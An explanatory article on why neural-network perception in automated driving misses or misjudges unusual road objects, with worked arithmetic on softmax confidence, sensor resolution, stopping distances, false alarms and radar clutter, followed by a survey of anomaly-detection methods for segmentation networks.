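# How neural-network driving systems fail to perceive unusual road scenarios

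## What counts as an unusual road scenario

An automated driving system uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle. In driver assistance, which the engineering body SAE classes as Level 2, the software steers and brakes while a human supervises and must step in when it makes a mistake. A robotaxi (Level 4) carries passengers within a defined area with no human driver responsible. Both depend on neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. For driving, most of the examples come from recorded traffic, which is mostly routine. Cars keep to their lanes, lights change, and people cross at crossings. A toy on a motorway or a deer stepping out of a hedge rarely appears. The unusual road scenarios that matter for safety are scenes like these, which a car has to handle even though its training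 included few or no examples of them.

### From sensor to steering

The classical design splits driving into steps, each of which passes its result to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, give the order as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control, with a further layer that locates the car on a map.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the strengths of the different sensors on the company's robotaxis. Cameras capture the colour of traffic lights and the lettering on signs. Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points, which shows an object's shape even if the object doesn't fit a known category. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that block a camera's view. Tesla uses only cameras, so its software must work out distance from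 images.

Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the road, its users and its obstacles. For images, it relies largely on two kinds of network. A semantic segmentation network labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or person, while an object detector draws boxes around objects and names their class. Tracking then links the boxes over time. If it matches a van 60 metres ahead to one that was 61 metres ahead a tenth of a second earlier, the system can calculate that the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. Prediction forecasts where each road user will be over the next few seconds, planning chooses a path among them, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

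In such a chain, the planner works only from a description of the road. If perception omits a mattress from that description, later steps are unlikely to add it back. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the design's weaknesses, noting that planners may receive late or simplified summaries that have already lost information from the original sensor data.

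End-to-end driving models are one way to address that weakness. A single network maps sensor data directly to a planned path, or to steering and pedal commands, and engineers train the whole network together on the quality of the final driving. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some of these models skip perception and motion prediction as separate steps, while others learn detection and segmentation as side tasks. Guan and colleagues therefore count a system as end-to-end even if it keeps a structured representation of the scene, as long as training shapes that representation to improve the driving.

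Companies disagree about how much to rely on end-to-end networks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of these networks and reports Waymo's view that a purely end-to-end system cannot meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since a high bar favours the firm with the longest record. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its own design, which falls between an end-to-end network and a modular system. In that design, one component fuses the sensor data and still produces a list of objects, and a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text) interprets unusual scenes. A decoder proposes a path, and a separate layer checks it.

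### Edge cases and the limits of training

Engineers use "edge case" or "corner case" for a rare situation that a system must handle with few or no training examples, and "the long tail" for all such situations together. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that whether something is an edge case depends on the training data, not on whether it would surprise a person. A construction worker in a high-visibility vest is a common sight, but is an edge case for a car whose developers avoided construction zones while collecting data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no scenes in rain or near roadworks.

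A related term, out-of-distribution, describes data unlike the data a network was trained on, so its training gives no assurance about its output. Koopman gives the example of training data that fall into two clusters, dry roads and wet roads. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and the network may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A flooded road lies far outside both, and the network has no basis in its training for a response. Dry roads that are slippery with oil or sand are part of ordinary driving but too rare to have appeared in the training data.

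A closed-set network must assign everything in an image to one of a fixed list of classes. If the list contains only classes such as road, car, person and vegetation, the network must label a sofa in the middle lane as one of them.

### A catalogue of scenarios

The scenes that have defeated driving systems, or that developers worry about, fall into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What the system must recognise | What a careful driver does |
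|---|---|---|---|
| Inanimate objects | Toy, lost cargo, tyre, furniture | Something lies in the lane; its size, and whether a car can safely pass over it | Slows early, moves over if the next lane is free, drives over only what is small and soft |
| Animals | Deer, dog, cattle | A living thing is on or near the road and may move at any moment | Brakes in lane and expects others to follow |
| Familiar things in strange form | Overturned truck, person pushing a bicycle, fallen motorcyclist | The thing is still a truck or a person, despite its outline | Stops well short of the wreck; gives the person a pedestrian's room and time |
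| Roads that cannot be used as expected | Closed ramp, congested entrance, work zone, flood | The map or the lane markings no longer show where the car may go | Takes another route, joins the back of the queue, follows temporary signs, turns back before the water |

The class of an object on the road is often the least important thing about it. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) separates things that are abnormal because of where they are from those that are abnormal because of what they are. A fallen tree is vegetation, a class that any driving network is trained to recognize, but it is dangerous because it lies across the lane. Size and contrast matter too. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, describes an automated analysis of one of the company's own models, which appeared to give too little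 weight to small, low or ambiguous obstacles, especially when they blended into the road surface or lay far ahead.

Animals move in ways that are hard to predict, sometimes in a context that no sensor picks up. Koopman recalls a person standing at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with what looked like enough room to drive between them. The dog was up on its hind legs, which was odd enough that he slowed down. He then worked out that it was straining against a cable leash too thin to see.

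The third group consists of known classes in poses or combinations that are rare in the training data. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. Krzysztof Czarnecki's laboratory at the University of Waterloo has collected about a thousand videos of such scenes. AutoTrader.ca's *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) mentions a person hanging off the back of a bus and a three-seater sofa lightly tied to a car roof. The sofa could fall off and become an obstacle in the lane.

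With blocked and altered roads, it is harder to identify one visible thing that makes the scenario unusual. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes reaching a T-junction in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where roadworks had closed the street he meant to take. A small orange "No Entry" sign about a foot off the ground marked the closure. Both remaining streets were one-way against him, so the only strictly legal option was to stop and stay there. Brooks drove the wrong way down one of them, and a car that had read the sign perfectly would still have had to choose between doing that and staying at the junction.

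An unusual scenario can consist entirely of ordinary cars, as at a congested entrance. A network may detect every car there, with the correct bounding box and distance, but not determine whether they are parked, broken down, or queuing for the same ramp. The driving system needs to know this to decide whether to pull out and pass them or stop behind the last one. A human driver can tell from the brake lights, whether the line is creeping forward, and the time and place. Brooks makes the same point about a single stopped vehicle. It is better to wait behind a parcel van, but to turn off at the first side street when behind a refuse truck, because the truck will stop again every few yards.

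*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) ranks corner cases by how hard they are to detect, from faults in single pixels, through changes of place or weather, to strange objects, strange scenes and finally scenarios that unfold over a series of images. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) gives an animal as an example of a strange object, people pictured on a billboard as a strange scene, and a person breaking a traffic rule as a scenario. Toys and deer are in the middle of the scale, and a congested entrance is at the top. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) adds that some scenarios go beyond perception, because the current image lacks the necessary information. The car has to get it from earlier events or from prior knowledge, for example that children may appear between parked cars.

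### Three different faults

When a car handles one of these scenes badly, the fault can be in different parts of its driving system. One such scene is a football-sized plush toy in the middle lane of a motorway.

- **Not seen.** The toy never enters the system's description of the road. The car holds its speed and its line as if the lane were empty.
- **Seen but misjudged.** The system registers something in the lane and gets wrong what it is. It might take the toy for a crouching child and brake hard in fast traffic, or take a concrete block for a toy and drive into it.
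- **Seen but wrongly acted on.** The description is right (small, soft, not moving) and the car still does the wrong thing, perhaps swerving into an occupied lane.

These faults need different remedies. More sensitive detection may help a system that missed a toy, but it won't fix a planner that swerves. Waymo's example of a burning vehicle shows that a system can misjudge a scene or choose the wrong action even when it has located every object correctly. The lanes past the fire may be clear, but the car should still turn round or take another route. At a congested entrance, a car might misjudge the scene by taking a queue for parked vehicles, or it might recognise the queue and wrongly push in at the front.

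Failing to detect an object and misjudging the space around it can look identical from outside the car. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes an empty Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck on a steep San Francisco street while a long pallet stuck out from the truck's tail lift. Brooks stood in its way each time. He concluded that the car had not seen the delivery driver at all. That may be right, but a car that had detected both driver and pallet and misjudged the gap would have behaved much the same. Only the system's internal records could show which fault occurred. An end-to-end model that keeps no list of objects may not hold such a record, and Waymo gives the difficulty of tracing decisions as a reason for not relying on such a model.

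### A finite list or an endless supply

Developers and their critics disagree about whether engineers can list edge cases and work through them one by one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, writing for Mobileye, argue that the long tail of rare scenes is huge, "but it is enumerable", given software that can name the kinds of scene in it. They do not expect more data alone to solve the problem. They estimate that a network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, falls roughly as the amount of data raised to the power of −0.1 at best. Cutting the loss from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 10⁴, would then take about 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Mobileye's alternative is an AI tool that sorts a model's failures into named classes, checks that each failure recurs across variations of the scene, and finds or generates more examples for retraining. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not report failure rates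 before and after this retraining, so it is unclear how much it helps.

Koopman considers the number of unusual scenarios infinite for practical purposes, because ordinary things combine in so many ways that change what a driver should do. For example, any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the correct response depends on how they are combined. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop and later go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign.

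Koopman (2018) also used arithmetic to explain his worry about the long tail. His slides for a NASA workshop imagined a car that meets one dangerous surprise per million miles and a developer who tests it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the car will meet each kind about ten times, and engineers can, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car will still meet 1,000 surprises, but these will cover only 1% of the kinds that exist. Fixing all of them would lengthen the average interval between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. The initial failure rate is the same in both cases, but the developer could tell them apart by checking whether the same surprises keep recurring or almost every one is new.

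The camps differ less in their views than in their slogans. Mobileye speaks of "effectively infinite variation" and leaves aside what it calls black swans, combinations too bizarre to train against. Waymo concedes that nobody can find every edge case on the road. Koopman says the question is whether developers can catch enough of them for the remaining risk to be tolerable, and he doubts that they will in the foreseeable future. Brooks, who is sometimes grouped with Koopman, mainly disputes the timetable. When a reader objected in 2017 that developers would list every odd situation and test it in simulators, Brooks replied that it would all get solved, but slowly, and that it might take thirty years in his own neighbourhood.

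For now, robotaxi companies cover the gap with remote staff who respond to cars' requests for help, but these staff can be overloaded. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog formed and, as Brooks recounts, stationary cars blocked junctions. Koopman is more concerned about cars that don't request help, because machine learning tends to be over-confident in exactly the situations its training left out.

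## Why a trained network can miss what is in front of it

Some of the reasons a car might drive into a toy on a motorway follow directly from how its networks and sensors work.

### A fixed list of classes

For each pixel, a closed-set network first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class on its list. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into positive numbers that sum to one:

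pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with the sum running over all the classes.

A network whose only classes are road, car and person might produce the logits 3, 1 and 0 for one pixel of an unknown toy. The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and their sum is 23.8. Softmax therefore gives 84% for road, 11% for car and 4% for person.

The 84% is road's share of a total split among only three classes, none of which is the toy, so it should not be read as the probability that the pixel shows road. Logits of −7, −9 and −10 would give the same 84%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A pixel that fits every class badly can therefore get the same softmax score for "road" as one that fits "road" well, which is why some anomaly scores skip softmax and use the logits directly.

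Mislabeling the toy as "road" is more dangerous than mislabeling it as "car", because it leaves the planner with nothing to avoid. *Fishyscapes*, by Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, shows a street scene in which a segmentation network merged a dog into the road with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) names lost cargo, wildlife and debris as objects at risk of the same error.

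Neural networks often classify unfamiliar objects with confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Training teaches a classifier only to separate the classes it has. A network trained to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to share the features that set trucks apart from cars. Uncertainty about which label fits also differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits. A distant vehicle that could be a van or a small truck is ambiguous even though vans and trucks are familiar, while the network may give the unfamiliar dog a single label with little uncertainty.

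Li and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They applied a standard method that measures how far the network's features for an image lie from its features for the training images. The method ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned the features that distinguish them.

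### Confidence far from the training data

A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) makes part of this precise for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

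If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Within that region, the gap between the highest logit and each of the others grows linearly with α, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 100%. If the constants are zero, doubling the input changes logits of 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0, which raises the probability of "road" from 84% to 98%. Multiplying the original input by five raises it above 99.99%.

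The theorem holds for almost every direction x, provided that no region gives two classes identical linear parts. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The theorem also requires that α can grow without bound, which is a more serious limitation for driving. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so no camera image can lie arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images.

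In one set of experiments, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 95% in its top prediction on new photographs of those classes. Its average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. A network trained on handwritten digits did better, and its average confidence fell from 99% on digits to 65% on pictures of clothing.

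Confidence tends to fall on unusual inputs, but not reliably far enough. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that this fall was a fairly general pattern across eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that guess is how often each class occurred in training. The paper attributes the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals inside the network, so that its built-in constants dominate the output. It also reports exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

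This helps a system that treats low confidence as a warning, but is less helpful if the system takes the most probable label. Road is among the most common classes in street images, so a drift towards the most common class would favour "road". Kang and colleagues did not test street scenes and mostly studied known classes in unfamiliar styles, so it is unclear how far their result applies to an unknown toy.

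Network design matters too. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation, a rescaling step common in newer networks, keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the data. Their proof is for infinitely wide networks, though small real ones behaved the same way. A network with bounded output can still be very confident. For example, if the top logit is 10 higher than each of two others, softmax gives it more than 99.99%. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that treating the network's final-layer weights as uncertain keeps its confidence far from the data below a limit that is less than 100%. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, showed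 that this limit can still be too high, and added a correction that makes the network maximally uncertain far from its data.

### A toy at 96 metres

Even a network with a class for toys can detect one only if it covers enough of the image. At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres a second. If half a second passes between detection and braking, the car travels 16.7 metres in that time. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes another v²/2a = 33.3²/14, or about 79 metres. The car therefore needs roughly 96 metres to stop, and if it first detects the toy from any closer, it must swerve or hit it.

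An object's height in an image, in pixels, is the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a toy 20 cm high at 96 metres is 2,000 × 0.2 / 96 ≈ 4 pixels high. The gap between neighbouring lidar beams is the distance times the tangent of the angle between them, so beams 0.2° apart are about 34 cm apart at 96 metres.

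| Distance | Height of a 20 cm toy in the image | Gap between lidar beams 0.2° apart |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 pixels | 7 cm |
| 50 m | 8 pixels | 17 cm |
| 96 m | 4 pixels | 34 cm |
| 278 m | 1.4 pixels | 97 cm |

At 96 metres the toy can fit between two rows of beams. If the rows fall at random heights, one row crosses the toy about 60% of the time (20/34), and two never do. If the beams are also 0.2° apart sideways, the toy returns at most one point, which software could easily mistake for noise.

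Whether four pixels are enough depends on the method. *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) gives what it calls a conservative rule of thumb for thermal cameras: a pedestrian must be about 20 pixels high for a network to detect them with high confidence. In our toy example, the pedestrian reaches that height at 20 metres, 0.6 seconds before impact. With the same delay and braking, a car can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at about 49 km/h or less.

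Some methods need fewer pixels to detect an obstacle. In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) used a pair of cameras with a focal length of 2,300 pixels and looked for anything that rose out of the road surface, whatever its class. They detected obstacles 5 cm high at 20 metres, a height of just under 6 pixels in the image. A 20 cm toy would be the same size in their images at 80 metres, which is still inside the stopping distance, but it would be harder to detect because a camera pair measures depth less accurately as distance grows.

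A vehicle needs more distance to stop when it is heavier or the road is wet, so it must detect obstacles from farther away. *R4D* (2022), a paper on estimating long distances, gives a stopping distance of 145 metres, rising to 183 metres for a loaded truck and 278 metres on a wet road. According to the paper, most lidars at the time did not meet the need for long-range sensing. The lidar used to record nuScenes, a widely used public driving dataset, gave usable returns only up to 70 metres, according to Scale AI, which labelled the data.

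Night also reduces contrast. The toy is visible against the asphalt because the two reflect different amounts of light, and the headlamp light that reaches them falls with roughly the square of the distance. At 96 metres they receive about a quarter of the light they would at 48 metres, so the difference between them also shrinks to about a quarter, while much of the camera's electronic noise stays the same. A grey animal on dark asphalt has little contrast to begin with. A thermal camera avoids this problem for warm objects, but a toy that has lain on the road for an hour is about as warm as the road.

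### The price of false alarms

A more sensitive detector would respond to fainter evidence but also raise more false alarms, and a car checks the road so often that even a tiny error rate becomes a nuisance. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly reports an obstacle in one of every 1,000 empty frames. On an empty road, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour. To cut that to one every 100 hours, the error rate would have to fall to one in 3.6 million frames.

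Needless braking is also dangerous. In Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, the engineer Sayan Mitra gives the example of a foam cooler that falls off a truck on a busy highway while another vehicle tailgates the automated car. Braking hard to avoid the cooler may cause a pile-up.

Developers therefore set a threshold for braking. A car should brake when the odds that an obstacle is real exceed the harm of a needless stop divided by the harm of a collision. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is odds of 1 to 100. If the odds of an obstacle in a given frame are 1 to 100,000 before the image is taken into account, the image has to be more than 1,000 times likelier with an obstacle present than without one to justify braking. A smudge four pixels high might be only 50 times likelier, which raises the odds to 1 to 2,000. The car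 therefore does not brake, and it crashes in the rare case where the smudge is a concrete block.

Requiring the detector above to report an obstacle in three consecutive frames reduces false alarms. If its errors were independent, there would be only about one false alarm in 28,000 hours. But errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, since a shadow that looks like an object in one frame will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. If each false report has a 50% chance of repeating in the next frame, about nine false alarms an hour remain. Waiting for the two extra frames also delays detection by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels nearly 7 metres.

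### Why radar data on stopped objects often goes unused

The same trade-off explains why a car might be designed to disregard stationary objects in its path. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but direction poorly, especially vertically. To a car's radar, a bridge 5 metres above the road and 96 metres ahead is less than 3° higher than a stopped car at the same distance. The bridge and the stopped car return echoes with the same distance and the same closing speed, which is the speed of the approaching car. Sign gantries and guard rails also close at that speed. A moving car stands out because its closing speed is different. Software that drops every return that is stationary relative to the ground removes nearly all the clutter, but it also removes any stopped car or mattress.

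Cars that keep those returns do brake for bridges. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) cites road data from the company comma.ai in which overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic brakings. The sample is small, but drivers have noticed the problem too. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported that more than 80 Nissan Rogue drivers had complained to US regulators of unintended automatic braking. Ten of them said the road ahead was clear.

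The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how Ford handled the trade-off between missing stopped vehicles and braking for false ones in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have detected but never registered as moving. Ford told investigators it chose this because the system might mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stopped vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, has no such cut-off but requires high confidence from radar and camera combined. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed and at night.

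In Philadelphia in March 2024, one of these cars struck a stopped car at about 72 mph with its hands-free driver assistance on. According to its records, the system first identified the stopped car as the vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 15 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the speed at impact by only about 6 mph. The module recorded only the vehicle that the system had selected as the one ahead, so its data cannot show whether the sensors had picked up a weaker signal from the stopped car earlier.

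### Rare things in an average

Training minimises the average loss over all the training data, and rare things barely affect that average. Suppose that one image in a million contains a toy, and that the network's loss is 5 on that image and 0.05 on each of the others. The toy image adds 0.000005 to an average of about 0.05. Learning to handle it perfectly would lower the average by 0.01%, the same as a 0.01% improvement on ordinary traffic.

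For segmentation the proportions are more extreme, because the loss is usually averaged over pixels. A toy four pixels square covers 16 of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a 2,048 × 1,024 image. A network that labels all 16 "road" and every other pixel correctly has a pixel accuracy of over 99.999% on that image.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rarity also makes the training signal noisy. Each training step follows an average of gradients, the directions in which individual examples would change the network. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) consider the case where only a small share ρ of the data is informative, and ordinary examples contribute nothing on average but still add random scatter. If gradients are typically as large for ordinary examples as for informative ones, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ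 times what the informative examples alone would give. With ρ at one in a million, a figure they consider realistic for safety-critical events, the variance is at least a million times as large.

The assumption about equal gradients is plausible mainly at the start of training, as Liu and Feng acknowledge. Once the network handles ordinary scenes well, their gradients shrink, and a rare scene it handles badly contributes a larger share of the total gradient. The theorem is better read as a reason why learning from rare events is slow than as proof that it fails.

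Developers can also change which examples count towards the average loss. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes training only on the examples with the highest loss in each batch, which improved a driving network's performance on rare events but somewhat worsened it on common ones. This approach requires a dataset that includes rare examples and a training task that uses their labels. Scale AI counts 493,322 labelled cars in the nuScenes dataset. The dataset also has labels for animals and debris, but its standard detection task excludes both, so training for that task does not reward a network for detecting either.

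### What more frames and more sensors can recover

These arguments show that a failure is possible. How often it happens depends heavily on whether the errors are independent of one another.

A car at 120 km/h takes 1.6 seconds to go from 150 to 96 metres from the toy, which gives the detector 16 frames at ten a second. If it finds the toy in only 30% of frames, and detections are independent between frames, it will find the toy at least three times in about 90% of approaches. Tracking can therefore make a poor detector useful when the misses come from noise, or from lidar beams that pass just above the toy in one scan and touch it in the next. Tracking helps much less when the network labels the toy "road" because of what it learned in training, since the same error is likely to recur in all 16 frames.

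Using two kinds of sensor can reduce the number of missed objects. If camera and lidar each miss 10% of objects independently, both miss only 1%. Lidar's shape data guard against the closed-set error, while the camera has finer resolution at long range. *R4D* treats the two as complementary for judging long distances, though neither was accurate enough alone. But a small, dark toy is hard for both to detect because it reflects little headlight and little laser light. The sensors' misses therefore overlap, and the share of objects that both miss lies between 1% and 10%. The exact share depends on the objects, the weather and the software, and must be measured.

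## How a network can be made to flag unknown objects

A closed-set network has no label for a toy on the road, but engineers can compute an anomaly score for each pixel alongside its label. The score should be high where the pixel belongs to no known class, and the driving system treats pixels that score above a chosen threshold as a possible obstacle. Most published methods start from a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images labelled with 19 classes, and differ mainly in how they compute the score.

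### Scores from the network's own output

The scores that need the least computation reuse numbers the network has already computed. One is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. Another is entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Maximum logit skips softmax and takes the largest raw score, with its sign reversed so that a weak match counts as more anomalous. The table shows all three scores for the toy pixel from the earlier example, a clear patch of road, and the edge where a parked car's tyre meets the asphalt.

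| Pixel | Logits for road, car, person | 1 − highest softmax | Entropy | −(largest logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 9, 2, 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −9 |
| Tyre edge | 8, 7.5, 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 | −8 |
| Toy | 3, 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.52 | −3 |

Softmax and entropy both rank the tyre edge as stranger than the toy. Maximum logit ranks the toy as much stranger, because the toy matches every class weakly while the tyre edge matches two classes strongly. Maximum logit also separates pixels with identical softmax scores, such as the clear road and a toy with logits of 3, −4 and −5.

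Maximum logit can flag familiar objects as unknown, because training fixes only the differences between logits, so their absolute size may vary from class to class. If ordinary trains typically get a lower top logit than ordinary road, a single threshold will flag trains. A variant called standardized max logits corrects for this by rescaling the logits class by class. Rescaling doesn't help if the network gives an unknown object, such as a toy, a high logit for "road".

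Entropy confuses things the network has never seen with things that are merely ambiguous. Shoeb and colleagues explain this in their survey by splitting the entropy of a prediction, averaged over many plausible versions of a network, into two parts:

total entropy = disagreement between the versions + average entropy of each version

Disagreement between networks is a better sign of an unfamiliar object than ambiguity on which the networks agree. Suppose that two networks each give a pixel a 50% probability of being road and 50% of being car. Their predictions are identical, so all the entropy comes from ambiguity. If one network instead gives road 100% and the other gives car 100%, the average is still 50% each, but all the entropy comes from disagreement. The total entropy is 0.69 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them, and with a single network there is no disagreement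 to measure.

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, and disagreement among them can be used to flag an unknown object. Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble by running one network several times with random parts switched off. Both methods multiply the computing time, and neither helps if every version has learned from the same images to label an unfamiliar object, such as a toy, as "road".

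### Redrawing the scene

Resynthesis methods can exploit that confident error. A segmentation network labels the image x, and a generative network G paints a new street scene from the predicted labels ŷ alone. A comparison D then looks for places where the painting differs from the photograph:

anomaly score = D(x, G(ŷ))

If the segmentation network has labelled the toy "road", the generator paints bare asphalt in its place, so the generated image differs from the photograph where the toy is.

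The comparison is the difficult step because the label "car" does not specify a colour. A red car may be redrawn in blue, and simple subtraction would flag it. Engineers therefore train another network to pick out the differences that matter. The SynBoost method also gives this network the segmentation network's uncertainty. JSRNet redraws only the road surface, which varies less than a whole street. Its successor, DaCUP, adds a filter that dismisses a suspicious patch if the patch can be predicted from the surrounding image.

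Complex or repetitive textures still cause false alarms, as de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*. In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues consider running time a key disadvantage, because the networks must run one after another.

### Regions that match no known class

Scoring each pixel separately tends to leave holes inside unknown objects and cause false alarms along the outlines of known ones. *Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) describes an alternative network that groups pixels into N regions and gives each region one probability per class.

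Mask2Former, a later network of this kind, first turns the image into a list of features for every pixel. It also holds a fixed set of learned vectors called queries, often 100 of them, which it refines using the image. From each query n it computes a mask Mₙ, with a value between 0 and 1 for how far each pixel belongs to the region, and class probabilities Pₙ, which include an option for "none of the known classes". The score for class k at pixel x adds up the contributions of all the queries:

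Lₖ(x) = Σₙ Pₙ(k) · Mₙ(x)

Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores do not have to sum to one, so a pixel outside every mask gets a low score for every class.

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, turned this property into an anomaly score. They found that most queries specialise in one class during training. When they switched off all but the specialised query, it still segmented most classes about as well as the full network did, although rare classes such as train, truck and bus suffered. The network therefore behaves roughly like a set of separate yes-or-no classifiers, and an unknown pixel is one that all of them reject. The name RbA stands for "rejected by all":

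RbA(x) = −Σₖ tanh(Lₖ(x))

The tanh function keeps each class's contribution below 1. A clear road pixel that scores 0.97 for road and zero for every other class gets an RbA of −0.75. A toy pixel that scores 0.05 for road and 0.01 for car gets −0.06, which is much closer to zero and therefore more anomalous. A pixel at the tyre edge that scores 0.50 for road and 0.45 for car gets −0.88, so RbA rates the edge as even less anomalous than clear road. Maximum logit would use only the 0.50 and place the edge about halfway between road and toy. Because RbA adds the classes' contributions, it removes many false alarms at boundaries and in background areas where several classes get weak scores.

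The score fails if the road mask spreads over the toy, because the toy then gets −0.75, like the asphalt around it. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* that Mask2Former learns to outline known classes only. An unknown object appears as the pixels that the masks leave uncovered, so its outline may be incomplete. RbA works only with this type of network, and its strongest version has about 200 million parameters, which the Shoeb survey describes as impractical for a car's computer.

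### Training on pasted objects

Outlier exposure trains the network on stand-ins for unknown objects. Engineers cut objects of classes that Cityscapes lacks out of a general photo collection such as COCO and paste them into street scenes. They then continue training the network, adding a penalty whenever it assigns a pasted pixel to a known class.

Maximized Entropy, one such method, pushes the softmax probabilities of pasted pixels towards equal values. For K classes, a suitable penalty is −(1/K) Σ ln pᵢ. The toy pixel's 84%, 11% and 4% give a penalty of 1.84, which falls to its minimum of 1.10 when each class has a third. Entropy then becomes a more useful warning, because the network has learned to give more even probabilities to things that look like pasted objects. RbA's version instead pushes the scores of all known classes towards zero. Nayal and colleagues used only 300 COCO images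 and retrained 0.21% of the network's parameters. UNO, a related method, adds a query that learns to find unknown objects directly.

It is debatable whether such objects are still unknown. COCO's classes include teddy bears, dogs and couches, so a network exposed to all of them has already trained on several of the hazards it is supposed to detect without training. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025), in *PixOOD*, object that choosing stand-ins means assuming what anomalies look like, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly". The defence is that pasted objects teach the network a general notion of an object on a road. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues argue that a real obstacle only has to resemble the stand-ins more than it resembles empty road.

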